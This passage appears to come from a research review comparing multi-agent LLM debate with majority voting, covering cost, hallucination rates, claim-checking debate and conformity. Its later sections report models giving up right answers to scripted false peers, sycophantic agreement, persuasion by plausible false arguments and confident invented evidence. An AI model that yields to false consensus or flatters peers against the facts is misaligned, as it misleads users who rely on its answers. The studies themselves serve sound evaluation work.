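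One debate system tries to stop a majority from drowning out other views. Between rounds, it keeps the responses that differ most from one another and are most relevant to the question, then has a model list and correct the misconceptions in each. This raised GPT-3.5's TruthfulQA score from 63% to 69% but left Llama-3's at 55%. The correcting model may have learned the same misconception.

More elaborate procedures have the same difficulty. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) adds a memory of past debates and an estimate of each answer's reliability. In tests with Qwen3-8B on questions that most members initially got wrong, all three debate methods scored below 10% on economics.

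### Giving right answers more weight

If debate loses about as many right answers as it gains, making members less likely to give up right answers might improve it. Choi and colleagues measured the possible benefit by using the answer key to fix a member's answer for the rest of the debate once it was right. Qwen's average rose to about 83% after five rounds, compared with 77% for a plain vote. Some of this gain is luck, because members could keep guessing until they were right. On the test with only two options, the rule raised accuracy from 51% to 60%.

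Without an answer key, the researchers used the majority as a guide. In one version, a member kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In another, it adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised the two-round average from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the vote's score. This is unsurprising, since the rules mainly preserve the answer the vote had already found.

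In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead have each member state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and give confident answers more weight. If right answers add 0.8 to the tally and wrong ones add 0.5, the expected credence of the earlier member with a tally of 3 to 2 rises from 0.6 to 0.64 after it reads five answers. Over several rounds, expected credence drifts upward instead of staying constant as it would in a martingale.

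The drift depends on models being more confident when they are right. If the two weights are swapped, expected credence falls to 0.56. Models are often overconfident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train theirs to state confidence accurately and to take account of other members' confidence. Shared misconceptions are the hardest case for this method, because a model may be confident in a falsehood that its training data repeat.

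They also made the opening answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping the five that differed most from each other. The table gives accuracy for five copies, and the last column shows the results with both changes.

| Test and model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.8% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
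| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5% | 33.9% | 36.1% |
| GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |

The gains on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, are the most impressive because the training did not include it. But the improved debate had advantages over the vote, including extra training that rewarded correct answers and twice as many opening samples. A fairer comparison would use a vote among the trained models over all ten samples.

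Variety in the opening answers did little on its own to improve accuracy. It raised the share of questions on which at least one of Qwen's five opening answers was right from 79% to 91%, but accuracy on most tests changed by only a point or two, and on MMLU the varied debate scored 74.3%, lower than the vote. Evidently it is easier to get a right answer into the debate than to get the members to choose it. Across 26,624 ordinary debates, the correlation between variety in the opening answers and the gain from debating was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

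### Comparisons at equal cost

Three members debating over three rounds, with the opening answers as the first round, make nine model calls. Researchers often compare such a debate with a vote over nine samples, but debaters also have to read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that *K* members over *T* rounds use as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, as

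*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent samples, where *r* is the response's share of the tokens in one sample. If *r* is 0.8, the nine-call debate costs as much as about 19 samples.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used the more lenient comparison, which matches the number of calls, with 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on common-sense questions, but it had no advantage over a vote across nine samples. Almost all the benefit of debating came from the first exchange. Mixed teams scored 84.6% after one round, 87.2% after two and no better after five.

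*Remember and Reweight* reported that its enhanced form of debate had a higher average accuracy than a nine-sample vote on all three models tested. But the vote's accuracy rose from three samples to six and again to nine, so giving both methods the same number of tokens might have narrowed or removed the gap. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), plain debate among identical models of 7 to 8 billion parameters was no more accurate than letting each model revise its own answer in isolation, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

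*Think More or Read More?* (2026) treats a model's token budget as divided between its own reasoning and reading other models' messages. With 8,000 tokens, a 500-token question and four peers' messages of 1,000 tokens each, a debater has 3,500 tokens left for reasoning, while an independent voter has 7,500. Under the paper's assumptions, voting does at least as well as debate unless the messages raise the accuracy that a model could reach with unlimited reasoning.

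*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) held only the thinking tokens equal. Its questions require a model to connect several facts, such as finding a person's employer and then the city where it was founded. A single model received the whole token budget, while two debaters, or several independent workers, shared it. A judge picked the best of the workers' answers, so their setup was not quite a vote. The figures are averages over two tests and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

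| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Debate | Independent workers and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single model matched or beat the other systems at every budget except the smallest, which is too small for useful reasoning. Debate did better than the independent workers until the budget became large, which is some evidence that exchange between models helps when the budget doesn't allow many full attempts.

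Tran and Kiela support their result with a theorem from information theory. Messages that a model writes from a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself, so an ideal reader of the text gains nothing from them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi draws the same conclusion for debaters who all receive the same prompt. But real models are not ideal readers. They get maths problems wrong even though each problem contains everything needed to determine its answer, and they often improve by working on it for longer. The theorem therefore does not rule out that debate helps models make better use of the information they already have.

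Debate should help most when members hold different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by splitting the clues to a four-option question among the members. The debate scored higher than a group that used less compute and did not communicate, but lower than both random guessing and a placebo debate with mismatched messages. The members evidently failed to pass on or combine what they knew.

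*PACE* also reviews nine earlier studies of systems in which models communicate, including debates. These systems beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat a vote over several samples from the single model. On average, the communicating systems scored about four percentage points lower than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget.

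### Where debate has come out ahead

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead of voting overall, because the questions that only debate got right were largely offset by those that only voting got right. A designer who could tell the two apart in advance would gain more than this average suggests, but the signals available before a debate were better at showing where it would do no harm than where it would help.

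Debate beats repeated sampling in a minority of comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed the results of three earlier studies, led by Zhang, Yang and Smit, and found debate-based systems ahead in 19%, 17% and 21% of the comparisons, respectively. In *PACE*'s own experiment on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used as many tokens. Mixture-of-Agents, the layered design with an aggregator, did not beat the vote either.

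Tran and Kiela's strongest result for debate came from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, the harder of their two tests. With a limit of 5,000 thinking tokens, debate scored 47.0% and a single model scored 41.9%. Telling the single model to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so most of the gap came from getting the model to think more. A single Gemini model also tended to stop well short of the token limit.

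The largest gains from debate are on logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Three models, from families such as GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first assigned a role to every character. They then discussed the characters one at a time, revising their views after each discussion, and voted on each role at the end.

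| Characters in the puzzle | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% |

These puzzles suit debate because a model can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements, so one member with a good argument can persuade the others. Wu and colleagues also found that teams did better when they had no clear majority at the start. When most of a team began with the wrong role, Gemini 2.5 Flash still reached the right one 34% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 4% of cases.

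However, the opening vote was a weak baseline. On the smallest puzzles, the average member working alone solved 35%, twice the share solved by the vote, probably because weak members outvoted a strong one. The debate also let every model reason again about each character, and GPT-5 could break ties. Wu and colleagues did not give a single strong model the same amount of extra reasoning, so the results show that the whole procedure works on these puzzles, but not how much of the gain came from reading other models' arguments.

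The most capable debaters in these experiments were 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini. Stronger models may be better at recognising a sound argument from a minority, as the puzzle results suggest, but they also start with fewer errors for a debate to correct.

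## Whether groups invent less in the reasoning they write

Most results on voting and debate measure only whether final answers are correct. A group could answer more questions correctly than a single model and still write as many false claims in its reasoning, or more.

Even a single model can choose the right answer and give flawed reasoning for it. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked physicians to grade the reasoning that GPT-4V wrote for 207 image quizzes from a medical journal. The model picked the right option 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. Yet the physicians found a flaw in the reasoning behind 35.5% of its correct answers, usually in its description of the image. In one case it correctly identified malignant syphilis but failed to recognize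 that the two lesions in the picture came from the same disease.

Newer models also reach correct answers through unfaithful reasoning. *GRACE* (2026) checks reasoning step by step against a supplied text, and 49.5% of the rationales with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. Sometimes the model had ignored the text and used information from its training that happened to match the answer key. Sometimes it had corrected a mistake partway through, but the mistake remained in the written reasoning. A right answer is still some evidence of sound reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models looked for defects in one model's solutions to competition maths problems. The panel flagged about one defect per solution when the final answer was right and nearly five when it was wrong.

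Combining models adds a step at which false claims can enter or drop out. Suppose three models each write ten claims. Nine are true and the same in all three, and the tenth is invented and differs between models. An aggregator that keeps every distinct claim writes 12, three of them false, so the share of false claims rises from 10% to 25%. An aggregator that keeps only claims made by at least two models removes all three inventions. The final answer may be the same either way.

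### Counting false claims one by one

The usual way to measure false claims in a long text comes from FActScore, a 2023 method. As *TriQua* (2026) describes it, FActScore splits the text into small facts and reports the share that a reference supports.

The measured share of false claims depends partly on how finely one splits the text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. It contains two claims, or three if "California exists" counts as one. If New York had no such ban, the share of false claims would be 100% with the sentence left whole, 50% with two claims and 33% with three. Repetition also distorts the score, because a claim that appears in three versions counts three times. *MedScore* (2025) adds that medical text often gives advice, such as "Take ibuprofen for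 your pain", which is hard to check because reference works do not contain sentences of that form.

Jang and colleagues used claim-level scoring to test whether groups hallucinate less. Their judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, splits each rationale into single facts that make sense on their own and drops near-duplicates. For an exam question, it compares each claim with the case, the answer options and a human-written explanation. If these neither support nor refute the claim, the judge reads the 20 closest matches from a collection of 346,691 medical passages. It counts a claim as a factual contradiction if any of this material refutes it, and as a fabrication if none of the material supports or refutes it. This overstates how many claims are invented, since a true claim may be missing from the passages.

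For questions about a patient's records, the judge counts claims that contradict the records or each other. A rationale's hallucination rate is the share of its claims with such a fault, and the study averages this rate over all rationales. Because the rate is a share, a rationale twice as long can have the same rate but twice as many faulty claims.

To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 150 of the exam claims themselves, without seeing its verdicts. They gave the same label only 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 between the two researchers and 0.55 between the judge and a researcher. The judge therefore agreed with a researcher at least as well as a second researcher did, but the two researchers often disagreed about what the reference supported. The judge and the researchers agreed least, at 0.44, on whether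 two claims contradict each other.

Random mistakes by a judge mostly blur the differences between systems. A consistent bias is more worrying, because it could look like an effect of collaboration if groups phrase things differently from single models. Two studies found such biases. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims, but GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator thought had support, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge with panels of three medical experts on 400 cases of possible failure in medical groups. The judge raised 48 false alarms and missed six real failures. Hallucination rates are therefore more useful for comparing systems scored by the same judge than as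 absolute numbers.

### One model against three kinds of group

Jang and colleagues compared a single model with the panel, debate and layered systems described earlier. They used GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, all with reasoning modes off. Each group consisted of copies of one model. There were three tasks, each with 200 items: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding statements in a discharge summary that the record of the hospital stay did not support, with an explanation for each choice.

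The group had a higher task score than the single model in 23 of 36 comparisons, which covered four models, three kinds of group and three tasks. That majority is not overwhelming, since 36 tosses of a fair coin give at least 23 heads about once in 15 trials. The best scores on the first two tasks came from groups of DeepSeek copies, but they answered only four more questions correctly than DeepSeek alone on the first task and three more on the second. The gain was larger on the detection task, where the best group raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 0.415 to 0.497.

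The 95% interval for the change in hallucination rate excluded zero in 12 of the 36 comparisons. The rate fell in four of these, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, spread over the other three models. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 36, so most of these changes are probably real.

The researchers then enlarged the groups from three members to seven for the strongest and weakest cases. The table gives the hallucination rates for three members, then for seven.

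| Task and model | Single model | Panel | Debate | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, GPT-5.4-mini | 15.3% | 13.1%, 13.6% | 14.3%, 14.8% | 13.6%, 15.1% |
| Exam, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7% | 32.6%, 33.6% | 35.1%, 33.7% | 32.5%, 33.7% |
| Notes, GPT-5.4-mini | 2.8% | 2.2%, 1.7% | 2.8%, 2.7% | 2.4%, 2.5% |
| Notes, Llama-3.2-3B | 14.2% | 13.9%, 14.5% | 15.2%, 14.7% | 14.6%, 14.1% |

Choosing GPT-5.4-mini over Llama halved the hallucination rate on exam questions, while no arrangement of either model changed it by more than about five points. Increasing the number of members from three to seven made almost no difference, with only one clear change in 12 comparisons. No arrangement was reliably best. With DeepSeek, the panel's two-of-three rule reduced factual contradictions from 5.6% to 4.9% of claims but increased fabrications from 14.7% to 17.4%, even though the rule should filter out scattered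 inventions.

Accuracy does not reliably predict these changes. Within one model, the arrangement with the better task score sometimes had a higher hallucination rate and sometimes a lower one. Across the four models, the more accurate ones generally hallucinated less, but there were exceptions. For example, DeepSeek scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini on both question-answering tasks but hallucinated more on the exam, in 20.3% of claims compared with 15.3%.

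### What the aggregator contributes

In the layered system, the researchers also kept the members' proposals fixed and changed only the model that wrote the final answer. These are the rates of factual contradiction on the exam questions:

| Source of proposals | GPT-5.4-mini as aggregator | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
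| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 6.0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing Llama with GPT-5.4-mini as the aggregator cut the rate from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini may have corrected the weak drafts, or it may have largely ignored them and written its own answer. The second explanation is plausible because the aggregator is also given the original question, and GPT-5.4-mini had a rate of 4.2% when it answered alone. If so, generating the drafts added cost but did little to lower the rate.

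The top row is more surprising. When Llama worked from GPT-5.4-mini's proposals, it wrote as few contradictions as GPT-5.4-mini, probably because it copied them. In most of the table, the result is close to what the better of the two models achieves alone, whichever position that model holds. The detection task fit this pattern less well. Putting GPT-5.4-mini in charge of Qwen's proposals barely changed the rate of contradictions with the source, at 10.2% compared with 9.6%.

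### Can models use corrections?

Jang and colleagues suspect that collaboration works through revision. A debater, a moderator and an aggregator all read text and rewrite it, so a model that is poor at correcting text should gain little from a group. To test this, they took each single-model rationale in which the judge had found a hallucination and asked the same model to answer again. The prompt listed the flagged statements and the type of error. For exam questions, it also included the passage that refuted a statement, or a note that no support existed. The model did not see the rest of its first rationale.

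GPT-5.4-mini cut its factual contradictions by 53%, its fabrications by 33% and its contradictions of the patient's records by 22%. DeepSeek reduced all three by 16% to 31%. Qwen had a clear reduction only in factual contradictions, of 19%, and Llama had no clear improvement on any measure. Llama removed most of the self-contradictions it was shown but introduced new ones. When it answered an item again because of other errors, it wrote an average of 0.16 new contradicting pairs, compared with 0.06 for GPT-5.4-mini.

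The models' order in this test matches their order in the group experiments:

| Average change in hallucination rate, percentage points | After correction | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −2.5 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.3 | +1.7 |

Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The match is suggestive, but Jang and colleagues say it does not establish a cause. DeepSeek does not fit the theory well, because it made good use of corrections but gained nothing on average from working in a group. One reason may be that the test showed each model its errors, whereas a group has to find them.

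Part of the improvement may also be illusory, because only the items with flagged errors went back to the model and the rest counted as unchanged. Items picked for their errors will tend to look better on a second attempt, even without feedback. On the discharge-note questions, GPT-5.4-mini answered 50 of the 200 items again and Llama 130. If errors fell on items at random, a second attempt with no corrections would seem to remove 75% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors and 35% of Llama's. Real errors recur much more often than that, and the imbalance between the models ran the other way on the detection task. Still, a control group that tried again without feedback would have made the result more convincing.

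The paper's broader conclusion is that collaboration redistributes abilities its models already have and does not supply the ones they lack. This fits the data well for groups of identical copies, since seven copies of Llama have no more medical knowledge than one. The narrower idea, that the ability to repair text is what matters, fits less well with the aggregator swap. Llama could not use corrections, yet it produced a rationale with few contradictions when another model gave it good text to copy, so a mixed group can help a weak member that revises badly. Apart from that swap, the study did not mix models, so it leaves open whether several strong models from different developers would filter out one another's inventions.

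### Debating a claim that is already written

Models can also debate whether one finished statement is true. In *Towards Detecting LLMs Hallucination via Markov Chain-based Multi-agent Debate Framework*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) split a response into claims and retrieved evidence for each. Three copies of ChatGPT then discussed each claim. One was inclined to trust the previous verdict, one to doubt it and one to weigh both views. If the last verdict was "true", the doubter spoke first in the next round, and if it was "false", the truster did. The discussion ended when all three agreed.

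Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, assigned each possible answer to a copy of GPT-3.5, which had to defend it against a critic before a judge. They wanted the model to consider answers it would never have sampled. Copies defending a false answer gave in more often than copies defending a correct one, although the critics also talked some copies out of correct answers.

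Forcing a model to defend a falsehood fills the debate with invented arguments. Gupta, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CSMAD*, a system from Amazon, try to get disagreement without assigning sides:

1. A model reads the claim and writes two opposing statements, a plain negation and a more natural rival. For the claim that chairs with cotton seats are durable, the rival might be that they wear out fast.
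2. A small classifier checks whether the rival really contradicts the claim. If it does not, the system uses the negation.
3. Two copies of the model work separately. One judges the claim and the other judges the opposing statement, each giving a verdict of true or false with reasons.
4. If one copy accepts its statement and the other rejects its own, the verdicts fit together and no debate follows. If both accept or both reject, each reads the other's statement, verdict and reasons and reconsiders, for up to two rounds.
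5. If the verdicts still clash, a judge reads both sets of reasons and decides whether the original claim is true.

The classifier matters because models are not very good at writing contradictions. In a sample of 300, the natural rival was a proper contradiction 78% of the time overall, but only 63% of the time for precise numerical claims. With the check and the fallback, the figure rose to 96%. Using plain negations throughout was simpler but gave worse results, scoring 79.2 instead of 84.3 on one test.

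The table shows macro-F1 scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that the researchers turned into statements, and SciFact, a set of scientific claims. An F1 score is high only if a system finds most cases of a given kind and raises few false alarms. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| Method | BoolQ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciFact, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | SciFact, Qwen3-8B |
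|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews its own verdict | 75.2 | 68.5 | 63.2 | 53.8 |
| Ordinary debate | 80.5 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 59.4 |
| Preset stances | 82.3 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 60.5 |
| CSMAD | 84.3 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 64.7 |

CSMAD beat the best competing method by two points with Claude and by about four with Qwen. It used 28% fewer tokens than the method with preset stances, but about four times as many as a model reviewing its own verdict. The comparison does not include a plain vote over repeated verdicts, a baseline that ordinary debate often fails to beat. Fang and colleagues included one, and their method scored 83.7 on BoolQ, compared with 80.3 for the vote, so debate over a fixed claim may have a real advantage. Both results come from models that are now old.

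CSMAD also has a logical weakness, because two statements that contradict each other can both be false. If a claim gives a phone's battery capacity as 5,000 mAh and the rival claim gives 4,000, rejecting the rival does little to support the first. Like the earlier test that queries two models about a claim and its opposite, CSMAD also misses any falsehood on which the model is consistent, such as the existence of a seahorse emoji. Retrieved evidence could help catch such falsehoods. *Tool-MAD* (2026) lets its debaters search for new evidence in every round, and reports gains of up to 5.5% and 35.5% over two earlier debate systems.

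Checking a claim is easier than writing an answer together. The text stays fixed, so the debaters' own inventions do not enter it, though they can still lead to a wrong verdict. Each check has only two possible outcomes, and designers can measure misses and false alarms separately. For example, human reviewers marked 23% of the 5,481 claims that Amazon had split from online shopping text as false, and CSMAD improved on the other methods mainly by finding more of these false claims. But someone still has to rewrite the text, and GPT-5.4-mini left about half of its factual contradictions in place even after being shown which claims were wrong and why. A checker also cannot detect a fact that the writer left out, unless it has another way to determine that the fact belongs there.

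### Confident bad arguments

Debaters have to tell good arguments from bad, whether they are writing an answer or checking one. Confidence might help if models were less confident when they argued badly. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) measured confidence by the probability a model gives to each piece of text it writes. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini discussed what score an essay deserved. The Constructor argued for a score range, and the Auditor looked for faults in that argument. GPT-5-mini then rated the quality of their reasoning and flagged severe failures, such as invented evidence or major contradictions.

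More confident arguments were slightly better on average. The correlation between confidence and rated quality averaged 0.34 for the Constructor and 0.18 for the Auditor. Severe failures were easier to detect from confidence, at least for the Constructor. In pairs where only one response contained a severe failure, that response had the lower confidence 80% of the time for the Constructor and 63% for the Auditor.

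Even these figures are probably optimistic, because Keramati and colleagues tried many measures of confidence and reported the strongest result for each comparison. They define a category of confident but weak arguments but do not count them, and essay scores have no factual answer key, so the study does not show how often a confident falsehood wins a debate. It does suggest caution about giving confident debaters more weight, especially when they criticise someone else's claim.

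## How a false claim becomes the group's answer

Suppose a model in a debate gives the right answer, reads two messages that give a wrong one, and switches to it. The model may have conformed, adopting the answer because its peers had given it. An argument in one of the messages may have led it to switch. Or it may have had low confidence in its answer from the start and would have changed it if asked again. The transcript can look the same in all three cases.

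Conformity describes a model's behavior and does not imply that the model wants to fit in. It can be sensible when the peers reached their answers independently.

### Peers or second thoughts

To tell these causes apart, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro to five copies of GPT-4o. They then had each copy answer 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed again, under three separate conditions. In the first, each copy was only told to reconsider. In the second, it was shown its peers' answers, and in the third, it was shown their reasoning as well.

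The copies changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw the other copies' answers and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. More than half of the changes made after seeing other copies' answers came from copies that had also changed their answers when reconsidering alone. Without testing the copies alone, researchers would have attributed all of the changes to the influence of other copies.

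Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as conformity only if the copy keeps its answer when reconsidering alone but switches to a peer's answer when it sees one. This happened in 960 of 3,277 cases, or 29%. In another 487 cases the copy kept its answer until it read its peers' reasoning.

Even the 29% probably includes some second thoughts, because a copy that keeps its answer on one request may change it on the next. The rate of second thoughts also depends on the model and the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider.

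The changes went in every direction:

| What preceded the change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reading peers' reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Seeing peers' answers corrected slightly more errors than it caused. Reading peers' reasoning, which is how debate is supposed to help, caused slightly more errors than it corrected among the copies that had not changed their answers in response to anything else.

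The changes in the last column don't affect accuracy, but they matter for hallucination because a copy that drops its own wrong answer for a peer's makes the group look more certain. If the three chatbots that invented different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation had debated and settled on one, the disagreement that exposed them would have disappeared. A designer who wants to use disagreement as a warning should record the answers before the debate starts.

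The copies did favour right answers somewhat. When at least one peer had the right answer, copies that were wrong adopted it 33% of the time, while copies that were right adopted a wrong answer 24% of the time. Both rates are adjusted for how many peers shared the copy's original answer. But of the copies that were wrong and stayed wrong when reconsidering alone, about half had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% had a majority of peers with the right answer.

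A copy's answer depended more on how many peers agreed than on whether they were right. In a further test, Hao and colleagues set the answers of a copy's four peers. The copy was right 6% of the time when none of the four was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 46% after reading peers' reasoning and 42% after reconsidering alone. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, full debate gained the group 107 right answers, lost it 107 others, and used 57% more tokens.

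### Good arguments and things that look like them

Hao and colleagues tested whether a debater needs a good argument to change its answer. In 500 cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, they showed it a wrong answer from one peer, presented in four ways. They gave the same messages to two other models. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
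|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| With general text that does not address the problem | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| With a plausible false argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

GPT-4o gave way more often to a message that merely resembled reasoning than to a bare claim of correctness, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave way less often. A false argument tailored to the question was the most effective message with all three models, so part of what looks like conformity is persuasion by bad arguments. The rates are far higher than an ordinary debate would produce because the researchers picked vulnerable cases. The length of the longer messages may also have had an effect by itself.

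Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, found that the number of speakers on a side, their titles and their confidence could also change the answer a group adopted, even when the evidence stayed the same.

### Right answers that groups lose

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared a vote on the opening answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. They used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in ten combinations of three members. Each test had 100 questions and five repetitions. These are five of the ten groups, with accuracy before and after debate:

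| Group | Common sense | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

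Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, but the largest losses were not. Those losses occurred in groups without GPT-4o-mini. The group with one of each model became more accurate on two tests, so mixing strong and weak members did not always reduce accuracy.

Members switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it, which looks like conformity. But questions that produce unshared answers also tend to be harder, so the member may have been less sure. Wynn and colleagues did not have members reconsider their answers alone, so their counts cannot separate conformity from uncertainty. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not reliably reduce the losses.

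Part of the problem may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) studies how sycophancy spreads between models. One of its measures is how often a model endorses a user's false claim when its private answer disagrees with that claim. The private answer shows that the model did not already believe the claim. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) varies sycophancy directly, using prompts at eight levels that range from favoring independence to favoring harmony over accuracy. Wynn and colleagues cite its finding that models disagree less as a debate goes on, and that accuracy tends to fall as disagreement does.

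Xu, An and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*. They call a shared false memory a Mandela effect, after the many people who wrongly remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. Thirteen models answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone, then answered again after reading a conversation in which all the other speakers supported the same wrong option. In one version the speakers were interchangeable, while in the other each had a role: one introduced the falsehood, one added invented details, one stressed the consensus, one posed as an expert, and one raised doubts before agreeing.

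| Share of originally right answers lost | Interchangeable speakers | Speakers with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 69% |

The roles made the falsehood more effective for nine of the 13 models. Knowing a subject well did little to protect the models. On general knowledge, they got only 9% of questions wrong when answering alone, but gave up 48% of their right answers when interchangeable speakers stated the falsehood.

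Because the peers were scripted, these figures show how far a model can give way to them, but not how often groups go wrong. The members of a real group would all support the same false claim only if they all started with it, as with the seahorse emoji, or persuaded one another of it. Xu and colleagues also did not control for answers that the model would have changed without peer pressure.

Training or prompting models to resist false peers can also make them resist correct ones. When Xu and colleagues trained a small Llama model only on examples of resisting false peers, its losses to speakers with roles fell from 99.5% to 18%. But the model then abandoned 38.5% of its right answers when its peers were right, apparently because it had learned to reject whatever they proposed. Adding examples of accepting good advice cut that figure to 1%, while losses to false peers rose only to 21.5%.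 Similarly, Hao and colleagues gave a prompt encouraging independence to the copies most likely to follow peers. It prevented both good and bad changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

### Agreement without a change of answer

Debaters sometimes keep their positions even when they write as though they have given way. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied newer models on 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some groups contained only copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined three different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. At each turn, a member was told to seek common ground, told to test the other's position hard, or given no instruction about tone.

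Tone had a large effect on what members said. They reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71% to 96% of replies under the friendly instruction and in 10% to 19% under the hostile one. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these self-reports mostly agreed with the self-reports. Yet members' last recorded choices matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the type of group.

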